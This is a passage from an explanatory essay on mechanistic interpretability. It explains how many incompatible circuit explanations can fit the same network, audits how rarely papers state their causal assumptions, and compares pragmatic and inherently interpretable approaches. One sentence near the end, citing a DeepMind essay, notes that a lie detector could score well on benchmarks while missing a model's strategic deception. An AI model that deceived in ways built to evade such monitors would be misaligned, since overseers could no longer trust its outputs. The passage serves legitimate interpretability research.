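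First, they tested every circuit (a subset of the network's neurons and connections) with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Second, they started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when their values were swapped. They tried only two algorithms, but both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

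Most of these explanations contradict one another because they name different intermediate steps or put the same step in different places. But some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a useless connection, since the count isn't limited to the smallest circuits.

In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may differ from large language models.

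### Overlapping and separate circuits in language models

Language models also have this problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They searched for one circuit, then for another with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. When they cut all other connections, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time.

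Each circuit also looked necessary, because removing either one and keeping the rest of the network reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. Tests of sufficiency and necessity therefore don't guarantee a unique answer.

Yavuz found alternatives even within groups of 12 neurons by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where swapping the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. The large foreign payment is similar, since its size and its origin are each enough to raise the flag.

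Different circuits may carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using words of different frequency. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare words generally worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared was enough for at least 99% of their performance. The circuits seem to differ because the search selected different connections from among redundant ones.

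A circuit found for one variant of a task doesn't always work on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It warns that many interpretability methods, including some causal ones, produce convincing results even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running the same analysis on such a network is therefore a useful check.

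### An audit of stated assumptions

Causal claims about a network's internals depend on assumptions, just as claims about pay or survival do. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined how often researchers state them. They list these assumptions for four common methods:

| Method | What a causal claim assumes |
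| --- | --- |
| Activation patching | The chosen components include every causal path; the swap does not activate parallel paths that are normally dormant; the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest |
| Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features | The features are the ones the network really uses; they can't be split further; each stands for one concept; none that matter are missing |
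| Matching a network to a simpler causal model | The match still holds under interventions; the search found a real match and not a statistical accident |
| Probing, followed by removal of the concept | The concept is located in a few neurons or a small part of the activations; the removal is complete; the change in behaviour reflects the concept |

In a first audit of 10 papers, none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions in part, and four did not discuss them. None included a test that could have falsified an assumption, although three partly checked how sensitive their results were. Five treated a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, as if it were enough to establish the causal claim, and three more did so in part.

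A second audit covered 30 papers and again found none with such a section. Between 19 and 26 of them used a measure of success in place of the assumptions, depending on how strictly one counts.

The second audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would almost certainly have missed a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu picked the first 10 papers deliberately and say that the results don't measure how common the problem is. Their main argument doesn't depend on the counts, because a good score on a test can't rule out a rival explanation that would score equally well.

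Some of the assumptions have already failed. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. That would be surprising if both autoencoders had recovered the network's own features.

### Building the concepts in

Developers can build concepts into a model's computation instead of searching for them after training, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Just before their model's final step, its internal state is a sum of contributions from named concepts plus a remainder, so each concept's contribution to the score of a possible next word is known exactly. On average, the model came within about 10% of the benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

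This shows how much each internal variable contributes at that step, but not whether the variable's label is right. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, so the label is incomplete even though the calculated effect would be correct.

### Judging explanations by their use

Another response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that if the aim is to predict or control a network's behaviour, several incompatible explanations may all be good enough. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

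*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks and began to judge its methods by practical tasks. The team's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives sparse autoencoders as an example. Researchers had mostly measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a network's activations, which was a poor measure of their usefulness. The team expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team then gave the method a lower priority, without needing to know the network's true features.

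This attitude causes no problems for the pay network. "Double the score and subtract the tutoring" and "add ability to the score" predict the same output for every file and every swap, so someone who only wants to forecast the output can use either.

A problem arises when two explanations agree on every case tested but not on later ones. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail elsewhere. The DeepMind essay acknowledges that a lie detector that only catches a model openly planning to lie could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

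In the review network, a user can predict every score in the original test without knowing whether h stands for sentiment or for the word "delicious", but would need to know which it is to predict how the network will score a new review that says "not delicious".
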